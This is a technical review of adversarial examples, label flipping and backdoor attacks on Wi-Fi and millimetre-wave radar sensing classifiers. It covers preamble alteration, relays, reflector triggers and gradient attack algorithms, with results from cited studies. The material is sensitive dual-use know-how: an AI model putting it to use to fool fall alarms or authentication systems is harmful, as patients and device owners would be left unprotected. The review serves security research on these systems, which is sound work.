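# Adversarial examples, label flipping and backdoors in radio-frequency sensing

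## How radio sensing works and where the three attacks enter

Radio-frequency (RF) sensing infers people's movements, gestures or identity from how they disturb radio signals. A person's body reflects, blocks and bends the waves crossing a room. A receiver that measures those changes finely enough can distinguish walking from falling, even in the dark, without a camera or wearable device. The usual hardware is a Wi-Fi device or a small millimetre-wave radar. Researchers have proposed RF sensing for health monitoring, gesture control at home, intruder detection and identity checks.

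Most current RF sensing systems end in a trained classifier, usually a neural network. Researchers first developed three attacks on other classifiers, mostly image classifiers, and have since applied them to RF sensing. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters while the system is in use so that the trained classifier misclassifies it. Label flipping changes the labels of training samples but not the recorded signals. A backdoor is planted during training and makes the classifier err only when a chosen trigger is present.

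The word "attack" refers to a technique, which can also be used defensively. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition...*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) put the disturbance in the household's own router to protect residents from a device that tracks their movements without consent.

### One push of the hand in Wi-Fi

Suppose someone sits at a desk, facing a router and a laptop that stand side by side, and pushes a hand towards them. The router is sending packets to the laptop all the while. Each packet opens with a preamble, a signal that the laptop knows in advance, so it can compare what arrived with what must have left the router. Wi-Fi spreads its signal over many narrow slices of frequency, the subcarriers, and for each of them Kim and colleagues write

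y = Hx + n,

where x is the known preamble, y the received signal, n the noise and H the effect of the path in between. With x and y in hand, the laptop can estimate H. If x is 1 and y arrives at half strength and a quarter of a cycle late, H is a complex number of size 0.5 with a phase of −90 degrees. These numbers, one per subcarrier and pair of antennas, make up the channel state information (CSI). Wi-Fi receivers compute it anyway, to undo the distortion of the path before they decode the data, and RF sensing takes a copy.

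The hand affects H because the signal reaches the laptop by many routes at once, one of which reflects off the hand. In their survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the CSI at frequency f as a sum over those routes, H = Σ αᵢ e^(−j2πfτᵢ), where αᵢ is the weakening along route i and τᵢ is the delay. The terms from walls and furniture stay constant, while the phase of the hand's term changes as the hand moves. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so moving the hand 1.5 cm closer shortens its route by about 3 cm, or half a wavelength. If the hand's term was strengthening the total before, it now weakens it. A 30 cm push produces about ten full cycles of this rise and fall.

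Raw CSI also contains errors from the hardware. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes the usual cleaning steps as phase correction, noise removal, filtering and normalisation. Some systems then apply a short-time Fourier transform, which shows how strongly the signal fluctuates at each rate from moment to moment, or estimate how fast parts of the body are moving. The result goes as a sequence to the network, often a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes it step by step and keeps a running summary. In Kim and colleagues' version, the network receives only the strengths of the CSI, without the phases, and returns a probability for each activity. The activity with the highest probability, here a push, becomes the label.

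### The same push in radar

Radar needs no packets. The type most common in sensing research, frequency-modulated continuous-wave radar, sends a chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs steadily at a slope S. The echo from a hand at distance d comes back after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, and by then the outgoing tone has climbed further. The radar multiplies the two signals and filters the product, which leaves a tone at the difference between their frequencies. This is the beat frequency:

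f = 2dS/c.

If a hand is 1.2 m away and the chirp's slope is 60 MHz per microsecond, the echo arrives after 8 nanoseconds. The chirp rises by 0.48 MHz in that time, so the beat frequency is 480 kHz. When the push brings the hand to 0.9 m, the beat frequency falls to 360 kHz.

Each reflecting surface adds its own tone. A Fourier transform separates the tones, and since each frequency corresponds to a distance, the output shows how much energy returned from each distance. The hand's beat frequency hardly changes from one chirp to the next, but the phase of its tone does, and a transform across chirps converts the rate of that change into speed. A transform across the receiving antennas gives the angle, because an echo from the side reaches each antenna with a slightly different phase. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha,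 Bi and colleagues, 2024) first builds heatmaps of distance against speed, then computes the angles and removes clutter to get heatmaps of distance against angle.

A gesture produces a sequence of such heatmaps, 32 frames long in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025). A convolutional neural network, the type familiar from image recognition, extracts the spatial pattern in each frame, and an LSTM tracks how the pattern changes over time. Singha and colleagues collected 10,650 training samples of six hand movements from 25 volunteers, and their basic network of this design reached 96.43% accuracy.

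Radar can separate reflectors that are closer together than Wi-Fi can, because it uses more bandwidth. A signal of bandwidth B can distinguish two reflectors by distance if they are at least about c/2B apart. That is 15 cm for 1 GHz of bandwidth, which millimetre-wave radars exceed, and 7.5 m for a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel, which is longer than most rooms. Radar can therefore show an outstretched hand as a spot in front of the torso. In CSI, reflections from the hand, the torso and the furniture are added together, and the classifier has to pick out the part that moves.

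### What the label stands for, and what a wrong one costs

Human activity recognition (HAR) classifies what a person is doing, such as walking, lying down or falling. The serious mistake is classifying a fall as something harmless, because then no alarm goes out. Gesture recognition classifies a smaller, deliberate movement that serves as a command, so a mistake triggers the wrong command or none. Han and colleagues treat gestures as a finer form of activity recognition, and in practice the two overlap. For example, Singha and colleagues use the term "activities" for push, pull, slides to the left and right, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns of the hand, all six of which most people would call gestures.

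User authentication identifies who is present from their gait, gestures or breathing. An error either locks out the right person or lets in the wrong one. Device authentication checks a transmitter's claimed identity against its radio fingerprint, the features of a received signal that identify the device that sent it. An error here either shuts out a legitimate device or gives an impostor access to the network. An attack that causes random errors is therefore serious for a fall alarm but mostly a nuisance for an authentication system, because an intruder needs one particular wrong answer.

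### The three attacks, stated exactly

Write f for the classifier, x for an input (a sequence of CSI or a stack of heatmaps) and y for its correct label. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The first condition keeps the change δ within a budget ε. Depending on the norm, the budget limits the largest single entry of δ or its overall size. Radio papers often state it as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the energy of the disturbance relative to that of the signal, in decibels. At −10 dB the disturbance has a tenth of the signal's energy, and at 0 dB the two energies are equal. To find δ, Kim and colleagues use the fast gradient method. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error, whereas this method holds the weights fixed, computes which change to the input would raise the error most steeply, and takes one step in that direction.

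An attacker can do this without touching the training data, but needs some way to change the input. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the recorded data or the classifier's input, which requires access to the victim's device. In an over-the-air attack, the attacker changes the radio signal before the victim's receiver processes it. A router can do this by altering the preamble. The laptop still compares the arriving signal with the standard preamble, so whatever the router added appears in the CSI as though the room had changed. The attacker can also set up a separate transmitter, as in the WiIntruder attack (*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, 2024). In both cases, physical limits restrict what the transmitter can change.

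Label flipping happens before the model is trained. The training set pairs each input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The attacker changes at most L of these labels, producing a new set z, and leaves every xᵢ unchanged. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2015) defines the worst case as the z that gives a model trained on it the largest possible error against the true labels. Finding this z is NP-hard, and an exact solution takes too long in practice for a large training set. The paper's approximations assume that the attacker knows all the training data.

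For radar, Singha and colleagues consider simpler ways of choosing which labels to change and focus on how an attacker could gain access to the labels. The people who collect and label the recordings might mislabel them on purpose, an operator might accept already mislabelled recordings from users or online platforms, or a contractor hired to do the training might falsify the data. These scenarios are more likely than they sound for radio data, because recording people's movements is slow and operators have reason to accept help.

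A backdoor combines a trigger with a target label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines it with a function P(x) that equals 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model must reach the accuracy its user demands on clean validation data. Whenever P(x) = 1, it must return the attacker's label l(x), which differs from the answer of an honestly trained model. In *BadNets*, the attacker runs the training and may alter any part of it. In the attack by Bi and colleagues, the attacker only contributes a small share of the training samples, with the trigger in the signal and the target label attached. The trigger is a small metal reflector. The model classifies a push as a pull if the person carries the reflector, and as a push otherwise.

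Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker has to act, and that places all three on the pipeline:

| | Adversarial example | Label flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | The radio signal, or the classifier's input | The labels of the training set | The training set or training process, then the scene or signal in use |
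| Time | During use | Before training | Before or during training, and again during use |
| Access the attacker needs | The victim's computer, or a transmitter in range | Whoever or whatever assigns the labels | Some training samples or the training itself, plus a way to present the trigger |
| Effect | Errors on the altered inputs | Lower accuracy, in some classes or all | Errors only when the trigger is present |

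Han and colleagues write that label flipping changes the labels in training data and degrades performance over the long term, while adversarial examples change the input features of test data and cause short-term errors on specific inputs. They also call label changes explicit and visible, and adversarial changes subtle and imperceptible. This last contrast is doubtful for radio. Anyone can see that a photo of a dog is wrongly labeled "cat", but, as Singha and colleagues point out, heatmaps of push and pull are not intuitive to read, so a false label on one is much harder to spot. "Imperceptible" also means something different for radio, since nobody watches CSI as it comes in. Han and colleagues describe a Wi-Fi attack, WiCAM, for which it means having little effect on communication quality.

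### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the label the attacker chose. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked samples on which the attack achieves its goal, so the same figure can mean very different things for the two types of attack. If an attack reduces a six-gesture classifier to random guessing, the classifier is wrong five times out of six, which is an untargeted ASR of 83%. But it outputs the attacker's chosen label only one time in six, which is a targeted ASR of 17%.

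Definitions of an error also differ. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes count any label other than the true one, while Han and colleagues count any label other than the classifier's original answer. Under the first definition, a sample that the classifier already got wrong counts as a success without any attack, unless the experimenters drop such samples first. For backdoors, Bi and colleagues report ASR together with accuracy on clean data, since an operator is unlikely to deploy a model that fails without the trigger. Label flipping doesn't alter inputs at the time of use, so the natural measure is the fall in accuracy.

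A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target model, while a black-box attacker has little or none. Without access to the model, the attacker cannot compute its gradients directly. A common alternative is to train a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and make examples for it in the hope that they also fool the target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were early to observe such transfer, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On handwritten digits, examples made for one model caused error rates from 2% to 87% in the others. A universal perturbation is one fixed alteration meant to fool the classifier on many different inputs. This is especially useful in radio sensing, where the attacker seldom knows which movement comes next. WiIntruder is both universal and black-box.

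"Black-box" covers a wide range of assumptions. Kim and colleagues ask separately whether an attack requires the classifier model, the length of its input CSI sequence, the time that sequence spans and the sampling rate. One earlier over-the-air attack in their comparison did not need the model but still needed the other three. They call their own system zero-knowledge because it needs none of the four, though it relies on labelled CSI, recorded beforehand for the same activities, to train its surrogate. Researchers also classify existing attacks differently. Han and colleagues list WiCAM as black-box, whereas Kim and colleagues list it as requiring the classifier model.

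Some surveys instead classify attacks by physical location. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View*, separate attacks on the signal source, on the channel and on the sensed target, and *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) uses the same division. Altering a router's preamble is an attack on the source, and placing a metal reflector on somebody's body is an attack on the target. This scheme helps identify who could carry out an attack, but it has no obvious category for label flipping.

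### From digits and road signs to radio

The three attacks have separate origins. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a classifier that separates two handwritten digits. In their example runs, adding one crafted point to 100 training samples raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They crafted the image as well as its label, so their attack was broader than label flipping, which Xiao and colleagues then studied on its own. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 for images with barely perceptible changes, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed that linear classifiers share the weakness with deep networks. *BadNets* introduced the backdoor with a network that classified a stop sign bearing a particular sticker as a speed limit, while losing less than 1% in accuracy on clean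 images. Han and colleagues date the first adversarial attack on RF-based activity recognition to 2020, against a Doppler sensor, where accuracy fell by up to 85%, and the first on Wi-Fi CSI to 2021. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) extended label flipping to activity recognition from wearable sensors, and Singha and colleagues extended it to millimetre-wave radar in 2024. Bi and colleagues present their 2025 reflector as the first physical backdoor against activity recognition by millimetre-wave radar.

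### How researchers test the attacks

The evidence comes from several kinds of study that establish different things. Signal analysis uses the equations of propagation to work out which changes to CSI or a heatmap a transmitter or reflector can produce. It can show that an attack is physically impossible, but not that a possible attack would fool a classifier. Digital experiments alter recorded data and measure the effect on the classifier. They are inexpensive, easy to repeat and able to expose weaknesses in the model, but they may assume changes that no antenna could make. Over-the-air experiments send the disturbance through a real room to a real receiver, so they include the effects of timing, noise and filtering, but their results may not hold for other rooms or equipment.

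Poisoning experiments train a model on data with flipped labels or backdoors and compare it with a model trained on clean data. The results depend heavily on how much of the training set the researchers let the attacker control and whether they assume anyone checks the data. Shared benchmarks run the same attacks against several models and datasets under the same rules. For example, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes test five network designs on four public Wi-Fi datasets, which helps show whether a result applies to Wi-Fi sensing in general or only to one laboratory's network and recordings.

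## What the physics of radio lets an attacker change

An attacker who works over the air can only change what a transmitter sends or what stands in the room, and the victim's receiver then computes channel state information (CSI) from the signal it receives. A perturbation made for an image classifier does not carry over to radio unchanged, because a digital attack on images can change any pixel by any amount.

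### An altered preamble multiplies the channel

Consider a single subcarrier and ignore noise. The receiver gets H by dividing what arrives, normally Hx, by the standard preamble value x. If the router sends x + b instead, the receiver still divides by x:

Ĥ = H(x + b)/x = H(1 + b/x).

The alteration multiplies the channel H by 1 + b/x, which changes the CSI by Hb/x. If b/x is 0.2, a CSI value of 1.0 rises to 1.2. On a subcarrier where signals taking different routes through the room nearly cancel and H is 0.05, the same alteration adds only 0.01.

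Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, tested this relationship with two software-defined radios. They multiplied one subcarrier's preamble value by factors from 0.5 to 3. CSI strength was 1.19 unchanged, 0.65 at a factor of 0.5, 2.35 at 2 and 3.59 at 3. Exact multiplication would give 0.60, 2.39 and 3.58. They also changed the subcarriers one at a time, so an attacker can shape the whole CSI curve across the 52 subcarriers of a 20 MHz channel.

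The receiver obtains only the product of the two factors. *Hiding Secrets in the CSI Quotient* (2026) uses the same effect to send hidden messages and describes the estimated CSI as a composite of the transmitter's artificial filter and the real channel.

The alteration b can also be complex, which shifts the phase. With b/x = 0.2j, the phase of the CSI shifts by 11 degrees, but its strength grows by only 2%. This alteration has the same energy as the one that raised the strength by 20%, but it is almost useless against a classifier that uses only strength.

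In *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023) attack a system that locates devices by their CSI. They conclude from the multiplication that additive perturbations, the kind used on images, are infeasible over the air. This is too strong for a receiver with one antenna, because an attacker who knows H can add an amount a to the CSI by sending b = xa/H, as long as H is not close to zero. The main obstacle is then finding out H. A second antenna adds a limit that remains even if the attacker knows the channels exactly.

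### One preamble for several antennas

Suppose H is 1.0 at the first receiving antenna and 0.5 at the second. Both receive the same preamble, so b/x = 0.2 produces estimates of 1.2 and 0.6, and the first is still twice the second. No choice of b changes this ratio or the phase difference between the antennas. The phase difference indicates the angle of arrival, so the attacker cannot choose the direction from which a forged reflection seems to come. A classifier that used only the ratio between the antennas would get the same input with or without the attack.

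With one transmitting antenna, three receiving antennas and 52 subcarriers, the CSI of one packet has 156 entries, but the attacker can choose only 52 values. Additional transmitting antennas give the attacker more values to choose, because each sends its own preamble and the receiver estimates its channels separately. Additional receiving antennas only increase the number of CSI entries.

If the attacker wants a change that doesn't fit this pattern, the best substitute is the nearest one that does. Kim and colleagues find it by projection:

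b/x = (h · a)/‖h‖²,

where h lists the channels at the receiving antennas and a lists the changes wanted there. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the first estimate by 0.2 and lower the second by 0.1. The formula gives 0.15/1.25 = 0.12, so the estimates rise by 0.12 and 0.06, and the second one moves the wrong way. If the attacker wants +0.1 and −0.2, the answer is zero. Nothing the router could send comes closer to that change than the ordinary preamble does.

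How much this weakens an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Kim and colleagues compared their projected perturbations with those of a hypothetical attacker who has a separate preamble for every pair of antennas. The projected attack needed less than 1.9 dB more perturbation to halve the classifier's accuracy, and less than 0.1 dB more to reduce it to the level of guessing. Their attack was untargeted, so many different changes could achieve its goal. A targeted attack needs a more specific change and could be weakened more.

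### The data that follow the preamble

Wi-Fi receivers use their estimate of the channel to decode data, so a false estimate distorts the data. Suppose the router alters the preamble so that the receiver estimates the channel as 1.2H instead of its true value H, but sends the data value u as usual. The receiver gets Hu, divides it by 1.2H and recovers about 0.83u.

Whether a wrong signal strength causes an error depends on how the packet encodes its bits. QPSK, a simple scheme, uses only the phase, so a wrong strength does no harm. In 16QAM, which carries twice as many bits, each of the signal's two components takes the values −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the receiver sets its boundaries at −2, 0 and 2. A 3 that shrinks to 2.5 is still on the right side of the boundary, but with half the margin against noise. If b/x is 0.5, the 3 shrinks to 2 and lands on the boundary. *How to Make 5G Communications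 "Invisible"* (2020), which studies perturbations from a separate jammer, likewise found more bit errors with 16QAM than with QPSK.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Secrets in Preamble*, when they set out to hide messages in Wi-Fi packets. They avoided the long training field, the part of the preamble that yields the CSI, because distorting it impairs decoding. They instead altered the short training field, which receivers use to detect the packet and roughly correct its frequency, and which keeps working as long as its pattern repeats. Altering that field doesn't help an attacker fool a sensing system, however, because the CSI doesn't come from it.

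Xiao, Huang and colleagues get around this problem by multiplying the data by the same factor γ as the preamble. The receiver then computes γHu/(γH) = u, so it recovers the correct data even though the CSI is false. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020) uses the same method to disguise the radio fingerprints of devices. It rotates the phase of each subcarrier by an angle that stays constant for the whole packet, and reports no measured loss of throughput. Reducing a subcarrier's amplitude, however, makes errors more likely, because at half the amplitude it carries its data with a quarter of the power and is more affected by noise. Kim and colleagues leave the data unaltered, so they have to keep the perturbation small enough for the receiver to decode the data.

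### Transmitters and reflectors elsewhere in the room

An attacker who doesn't control the router needs a transmitter of their own. In WiIntruder, its signal adds to the router's, and the receiver estimates

Ĥ = H + Gp,

where p is the perturbation and G is the channel from the attacker's transmitter to the receiver. The change no longer depends on H, and it can alter the ratio between antennas because G generally has a different ratio. But G now fixes the pattern across the antennas, and the attacker has to know G to predict what p will do. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* proposes to infer it from the access point's own packets, on the assumption that the channel is the same in both directions.

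Timing is harder, because waves add or cancel according to their phase, and at 5 GHz a delay of 0.1 nanoseconds is half a cycle. With that delay, a perturbation meant to raise the CSI from 1.0 to 1.2 would lower it to 0.8. Detecting the router's preamble and responding to it takes too long for such precision, so WiIntruder uses a perturbation optimised to work under a random phase shift. The random shift makes it difficult to produce any particular change in the CSI. An altered preamble avoids the problem, because the perturbation is part of the packet.

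An attacker can also relay the signal. *WiAdv* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that picks up the router's signal, rotates its phase at a steady rate and retransmits it, imitating a reflection from a moving object. When the length of a reflected path changes at speed v, the signal has a Doppler shift of fv/c, where f is its frequency and c is the speed of light. At 5 GHz, the relay can therefore imitate a path length changing at 1.5 m/s by rotating the phase through 25 cycles a second.

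The Doppler profile that the victim's system computes, a plot of such shifts over time, looks much like an image, but an attacker cannot use the relay to alter it freely. Many systems keep only the strongest moving component, so forging several speeds at once is pointless. A relay with one omnidirectional antenna also produces nearly the same profile at every receiver, and the system that Zhou and colleagues attacked has six receivers, so the attacker cannot simply replay a recording of the wanted gesture. Each speed must also last long enough to register as a frequency. Perturbations made of many short steps therefore succeeded in 26% of physical trials, compared with 74% for those that changed speed as seldom as possible.

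A radar receives the signal it transmits, so there is no separate router to tamper with. An outsider has to add a reflector or a transmitter to the scene. A reflector's energy appears in the heatmap at its own distance, speed and angle, and some of it spills into neighbouring cells. The attacker can move the reflector or choose a larger one, but cannot change one cell of the heatmap without changing others.

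### Acting before the gesture is over

An altered preamble changes the CSI by Hb/x, so an attacker who wants a specific change must know H when transmitting. A router can estimate H from packets that the victim's device sends back, but the estimate becomes inaccurate as people move. Kim and colleagues calculate the coherence time, which is how long the estimate remains usable, as 1/(2f_D), where f_D is the Doppler shift. For a person moving at 1.5 m/s, f_D is 25 Hz at 5 GHz, so the coherence time is 20 milliseconds. At 2.4 GHz it is about 42 milliseconds.

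In these figures, 1.5 m/s is the rate at which the path length changes. If somebody walks at that speed straight towards a router and laptop side by side, the reflected path shortens twice as fast, so the 20 milliseconds become 10.

The router has to send the perturbation while the gesture is still in progress, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can have the complete image before computing anything. The standard gradient calculation uses the whole recording, including the part of the gesture still to come, so the attacker must either predict the right perturbation from recent CSI or use a universal one.

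The attacker also doesn't know where the classifier's input begins and ends. Most of the classifiers that Kim and colleagues tested use 1.6 or 2 seconds of CSI, sampled 100 to 1,000 times a second. Gradient methods tend to concentrate the perturbation on the moments that matter most to the surrogate model. If the target's window misses those moments, it includes only the weaker parts of the perturbation. Spreading the perturbation evenly over time reduces this risk, but the attack then no longer focuses on where the classifier is weakest.

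### Receiver steps with no usable gradient

The fast gradient method works backwards from the classifier's error to its input. To find the best signal to transmit, it would have to continue back through the receiver, where some steps have no usable gradient. The simplest example is rounding to whole numbers in a converter. Raising the input from 3.1 to 3.2 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but raising it from 3.4 to 3.6 makes the output jump from 3 to 4. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes attribute the same problem to synchronisation and to automatic gain control, which adjusts the receiver's amplification to the strength of the incoming signal. Zhou and colleagues also found it in the preprocessing between the CSI and the classifier.

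Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the preprocessing and classifier together as a black box. They test candidate Doppler patterns on it and keep those that raise its confidence in the target label. This method needs no gradients, but it requires a copy of the system that returns confidence values.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes instead alter the CSI directly, after the receiver has extracted it. They argue that this sets an upper bound on any over-the-air attack, because multiplying the CSI x by α is the same as adding (α − 1)x. The argument is sound for the best possible alteration within a budget, but a gradient search may not find that alteration. A low success rate in such an experiment therefore does not prove that an over-the-air attack would do no better.

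### How large the budgets are

Decibels make it hard to see how big a perturbation is. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes state their budgets as signal-to-noise ratios, with the perturbation counted as the noise, so the PSR is the same number with a minus sign. They convert it into a norm, the overall size of the perturbation relative to the signal, with

‖δ‖/‖x‖ = 10^(−SNR/20).

| Signal-to-perturbation ratio | PSR | Perturbation's energy, as a share of the signal's | Perturbation's norm, as a share of the signal's |
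|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | −40 dB | 0.01% | 1% |
| 20 dB | −20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| 5 dB | −5 dB | 32% | 56% |

At 5 dB the perturbation is more than half the size of the signal, which is hard to call subtle. Even at 20 dB it may be too large, because the signal in this ratio includes the direct path and the reflections from walls and furniture, which carry no information about the gesture. If the hand's reflection made up 5% of the CSI, a perturbation at 20 dB would be twice as large as that reflection.

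Papers also compute the ratio differently. Xiao, Huang and colleagues use the ratio of norms, as in the table, and their typical −18 dB is about 13%. Li and colleagues don't convert the ratio to decibels and set the threshold at 0.05, which would be −26 dB. Kim and colleagues average the ratio of amplitudes over time, subcarriers and transmitting antennas. On the usual conversion, −4 dB in their paper means a perturbation 63% as strong as the preamble.

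Averaging amplitudes can hide differences in energy. A perturbation at 10% of the preamble's strength throughout has the same average as one at 50% for a fifth of the time and zero otherwise, but the second has five times the energy. Similarly, a limit on total size doesn't control how the change is distributed across subcarriers. If all 52 subcarriers are equally strong, a ratio of 0.05 permits a change of 5% on each of them, or of 36% on a single one.

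*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) tested a one-step gradient attack on classifiers that identify a signal's modulation. Raising the perturbation's energy did not always help the attacker, and the most effective level varied by modulation.

### Compared with images and text

According to Zhou and colleagues, an attacker has a smaller space of possible changes to search in radio than in images. Each pixel in an image can be changed freely and independently. Over the air, antennas share a preamble, neighbouring moments in the signal depend on each other and the hardware restricts the rest, so most changes that would fool the classifier are unavailable. This contrast applies to digital attacks on images. A sticker on a road sign is closer to the radio case, because it also has to cope with distance, angle and light.

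In their work on hidden messages, Pan and colleagues describe two more ways that radio signals differ from images, and both apply to attacks. An altered Wi-Fi signal must still work as a signal, while an altered image only has to look acceptable. A radio signal also picks up echoes and noise on the way, whereas an image file can arrive exactly as it was saved.

Text also differs from radio because it consists of discrete tokens. An attacker has to replace a word rather than alter it slightly, and the gradient may point towards something that is not a word. A reader can also inspect every replacement. Radio signals vary continuously, so an attacker can make small changes, and gradients are meaningful except where the receiver interrupts them.

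Radio gives the attacker more room in one respect, because people cannot see it. Zhou and colleagues raise the relay's power until the forged reflection drowns out the real one. Doing the same to a photograph would be like painting over most of it, which people would notice.

### What "unnoticeable" has meant

Authors who call a radio attack unnoticeable have had to find a substitute for the human eye, and they have chosen different ones.

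The most common constraint on a perturbation is that it must be small. Xiao, Huang and colleagues keep every multiplying factor between 0.85 and 1.15 and penalise jumps between neighbouring subcarriers. WiIntruder limits the largest entry of the perturbation and switches between many variants, so that a defender cannot learn one fixed pattern and remove it.

Li and colleagues limit the size of the attacker's change and also require that communication still work. In their test, packet loss rose from 14.24% to 16.23% under attack. That two-point increase is small for a link already losing one packet in seven, but it would be much easier to spot on a link that normally loses 1%.

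Gopalakrishnan and Hailes require the altered data to have plausible channel statistics. They filter the perturbation so that it varies across subcarriers, time and antennas much as a real indoor channel does, and they penalise altered data that depart from the distribution of clean data.

An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a router rotates every second subcarrier by 180 degrees for the whole packet, the receiver still decodes the data correctly. But each rotated CSI value changes from H to −H, so the PSR is +3 dB, and no ordinary room reverses the sign of every second subcarrier. A 36% spike on a single subcarrier stays within a size limit of 0.05 but looks nothing like an indoor channel. A relay that imitates a walking person may be entirely plausible and still far exceed any size limit.

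The size of a perturbation doesn't determine how much it damages communication either. In *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"*, weak adversarial perturbations caused more bit errors than random noise under the same power limit. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also found that adversarial perturbations did more damage than noise, but the difference was less than 1% with perturbations 14 dB below the signal. Designers of attacks on signal classifiers have known for some time that fooling the classifier can conflict with preserving communication. *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes earlier work that trains an attack with separately weighted penalties for failing to fool the classifier, damaging communication and using power.

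Bit error rate and packet success can give different impressions of how much a perturbation disrupts communication. At −4 dB, Kim and colleagues measured a bit error rate of 3 in 10,000. If such errors fell evenly over packets of 8,000 bits, only about 9% of packets would arrive intact. In fact 99.7% did, because the errors were concentrated in a few packets whose channel estimates were badly wrong. Judged by packet success, this perturbation is almost harmless, even though it is 63% as strong as the preamble.

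Whether an attack is noticeable also depends on who or what is checking the signal. In one example from *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, the perturbation was hard to distinguish in the component of the signal that carried the data but plainly visible in the other. Li and colleagues' attack is unnoticeable to someone using the Wi-Fi, but they acknowledge that their altered preambles may leave fluctuations in the phase of the CSI, which a program could look for.

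## Experiments that alter recorded signals

The earliest studies of adversarial examples in RF sensing altered saved CSI arrays and radar heatmaps, using algorithms taken almost unchanged from image research.

### The algorithms on a CSI array

The best-known one-step gradient method, the fast gradient sign method, computes

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where J is the classifier's error on input x with correct label y, and ∇ₓJ lists how fast that error rises with each entry of x. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every entry by the same amount ε. Suppose three CSI strengths are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.30, and their gradients are 0.80, −0.10 and 0.02. With ε = 0.01, the altered strengths are 1.01, 0.59 and 0.31.

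Such small changes matter because they add up across many entries. Two seconds of CSI can contain 500 packets of 90 values each, or 45,000 entries. If the gradient at each entry has a size of 0.001, moving every entry by 0.01 in the direction that increases the error raises it by about 0.45. With cross-entropy, the usual error function, that cuts the probability of the correct label by more than a third.

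A variant keeps the relative sizes of the gradients and scales the whole list to the permitted energy. In the example with three strengths, the changes become 0.0172, −0.0021 and 0.0004. They have the same total energy as the sign-based changes but raise the error by about 50% more, because most of the energy goes to the entry with the largest effect on the error. Taking signs works better when the budget limits the largest single change, and scaling works better when it limits total energy. For a targeted attack, the experimenter puts the target label into J and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it.

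The gradient is only accurate near the point where it was computed, so one long step can overshoot. The basic iterative method takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the clip keeps each entry within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent extends this to other budgets, for example by shrinking a perturbation whose overall size exceeds the limit. A momentum version adds the gradients of earlier steps to the current one, which makes the search less likely to stall and its results more likely to work against other models.

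These methods fix the size of the perturbation and look for the largest error. The Carlini-Wagner attack treats size as something to minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ).

The function g is positive while the attack fails and zero or negative when it succeeds, and c sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the perturbation small. In a targeted attack, g can be the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. If the target, "pull", scores 3 and the highest-scoring other label, "push", scores 8, g is 5. Many versions continue until the target leads by a chosen margin, which makes the perturbation more robust but larger. Li and colleagues later built on this optimisation in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing* to design changes to transmitted packets.

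DeepFool, another method for finding small perturbations, treats the boundary between two labels as a flat surface. It finds the distance to that boundary by dividing the current label's lead in score by the size of the difference between the two labels' gradients. DeepFool does this for every other label, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes.

### First tests on Doppler sensors and Wi-Fi

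In *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, Yang, Zhao and Yan (2020) attacked a system for monitoring hospital patients. The system used a small convolutional network to classify a series of readings from two Doppler motion sensors as walking, lying on a bed, turning on a bed or no vital signs. The researchers worried most that the network would classify a patient without vital signs as lying in bed. They recorded the "no vital signs" class in an empty room.

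The attacks were white-box and untargeted. The iterative method reduced average accuracy over the four classes from 92% to 42%. Accuracy fell from 97% to 11% for "no vital signs", from 87% to 32% for walking, from 91% to 56% for turning and from 93% to 69% for lying. The one-step method reduced the average to 56%, and Carlini-Wagner reduced it about as much as the iterative method. Han and colleagues' survey cites this study for a fall in accuracy of up to 85%, a figure that applies only to the "no vital signs" class under the iterative method.

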